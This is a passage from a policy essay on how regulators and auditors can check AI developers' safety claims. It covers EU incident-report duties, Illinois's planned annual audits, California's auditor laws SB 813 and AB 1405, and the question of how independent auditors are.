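Unlike ordinary readers, outsiders with access to a company's records can compare published results with the original logs, ask for a list of every test the company ran, and check whether a redaction hides what the company says it hides. Under the Code, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release and give them to the AI Office on request. So European officials could already check a company's figures, if they have enough staff to request and review the records.

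Reports of serious incidents may be the most useful evidence, because companies don't choose when incidents happen. Signatories must give the AI Office the dates, the harm and the chain of events. They must also explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, and describe any pattern of near misses. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. An official could compare the report with the company's framework to see whether the framework accurately described the safeguard that failed. OpenAI's sentence about its sandboxes would be a good first one to check.

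Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework, so the audit will show little if the framework is vague, as Gallagher argued about Anthropic's. But a company could make the audit more useful by promising in its framework to publish the result of every test for severe risks. The auditor would then have to look for missing results, which would deal with selective reporting.

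The value of an audit also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The European Commission defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management. A small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet that definition. Anthropic has addressed part of the problem for its Risk Reports by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the outside reviewers the company selects.

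California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, summarises them:

- SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations. The criteria for approving them are due by 1 May 2027. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the scheme is relevant to the company's liability but doesn't settle it.
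- AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register for anyone who audits AI, with standards for independence and reporting, starting in 2029.

The voluntary scheme gives careful companies a reason to hire auditors, since an audit might help them in court, but it does little about companies that have something to hide. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the auditor laws and to recommend by 16 November whether to make independent verification compulsory. Moses adds that the agencies had to consider auditors who work inside the companies.

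Even compulsory audits would need skilled auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a proposed federal framework relies on things that don't exist yet, including methods for evaluating severe risks and a body of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take several years to build. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

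Illinois's first audits will begin a year before California opens its register, which comes with independence standards. Until then, readers will need to scrutinize the auditors' reports as closely as the companies'. An auditor who writes only that a company "complied in all material respects" tells the public much less than one who lists the records examined and the problems found.
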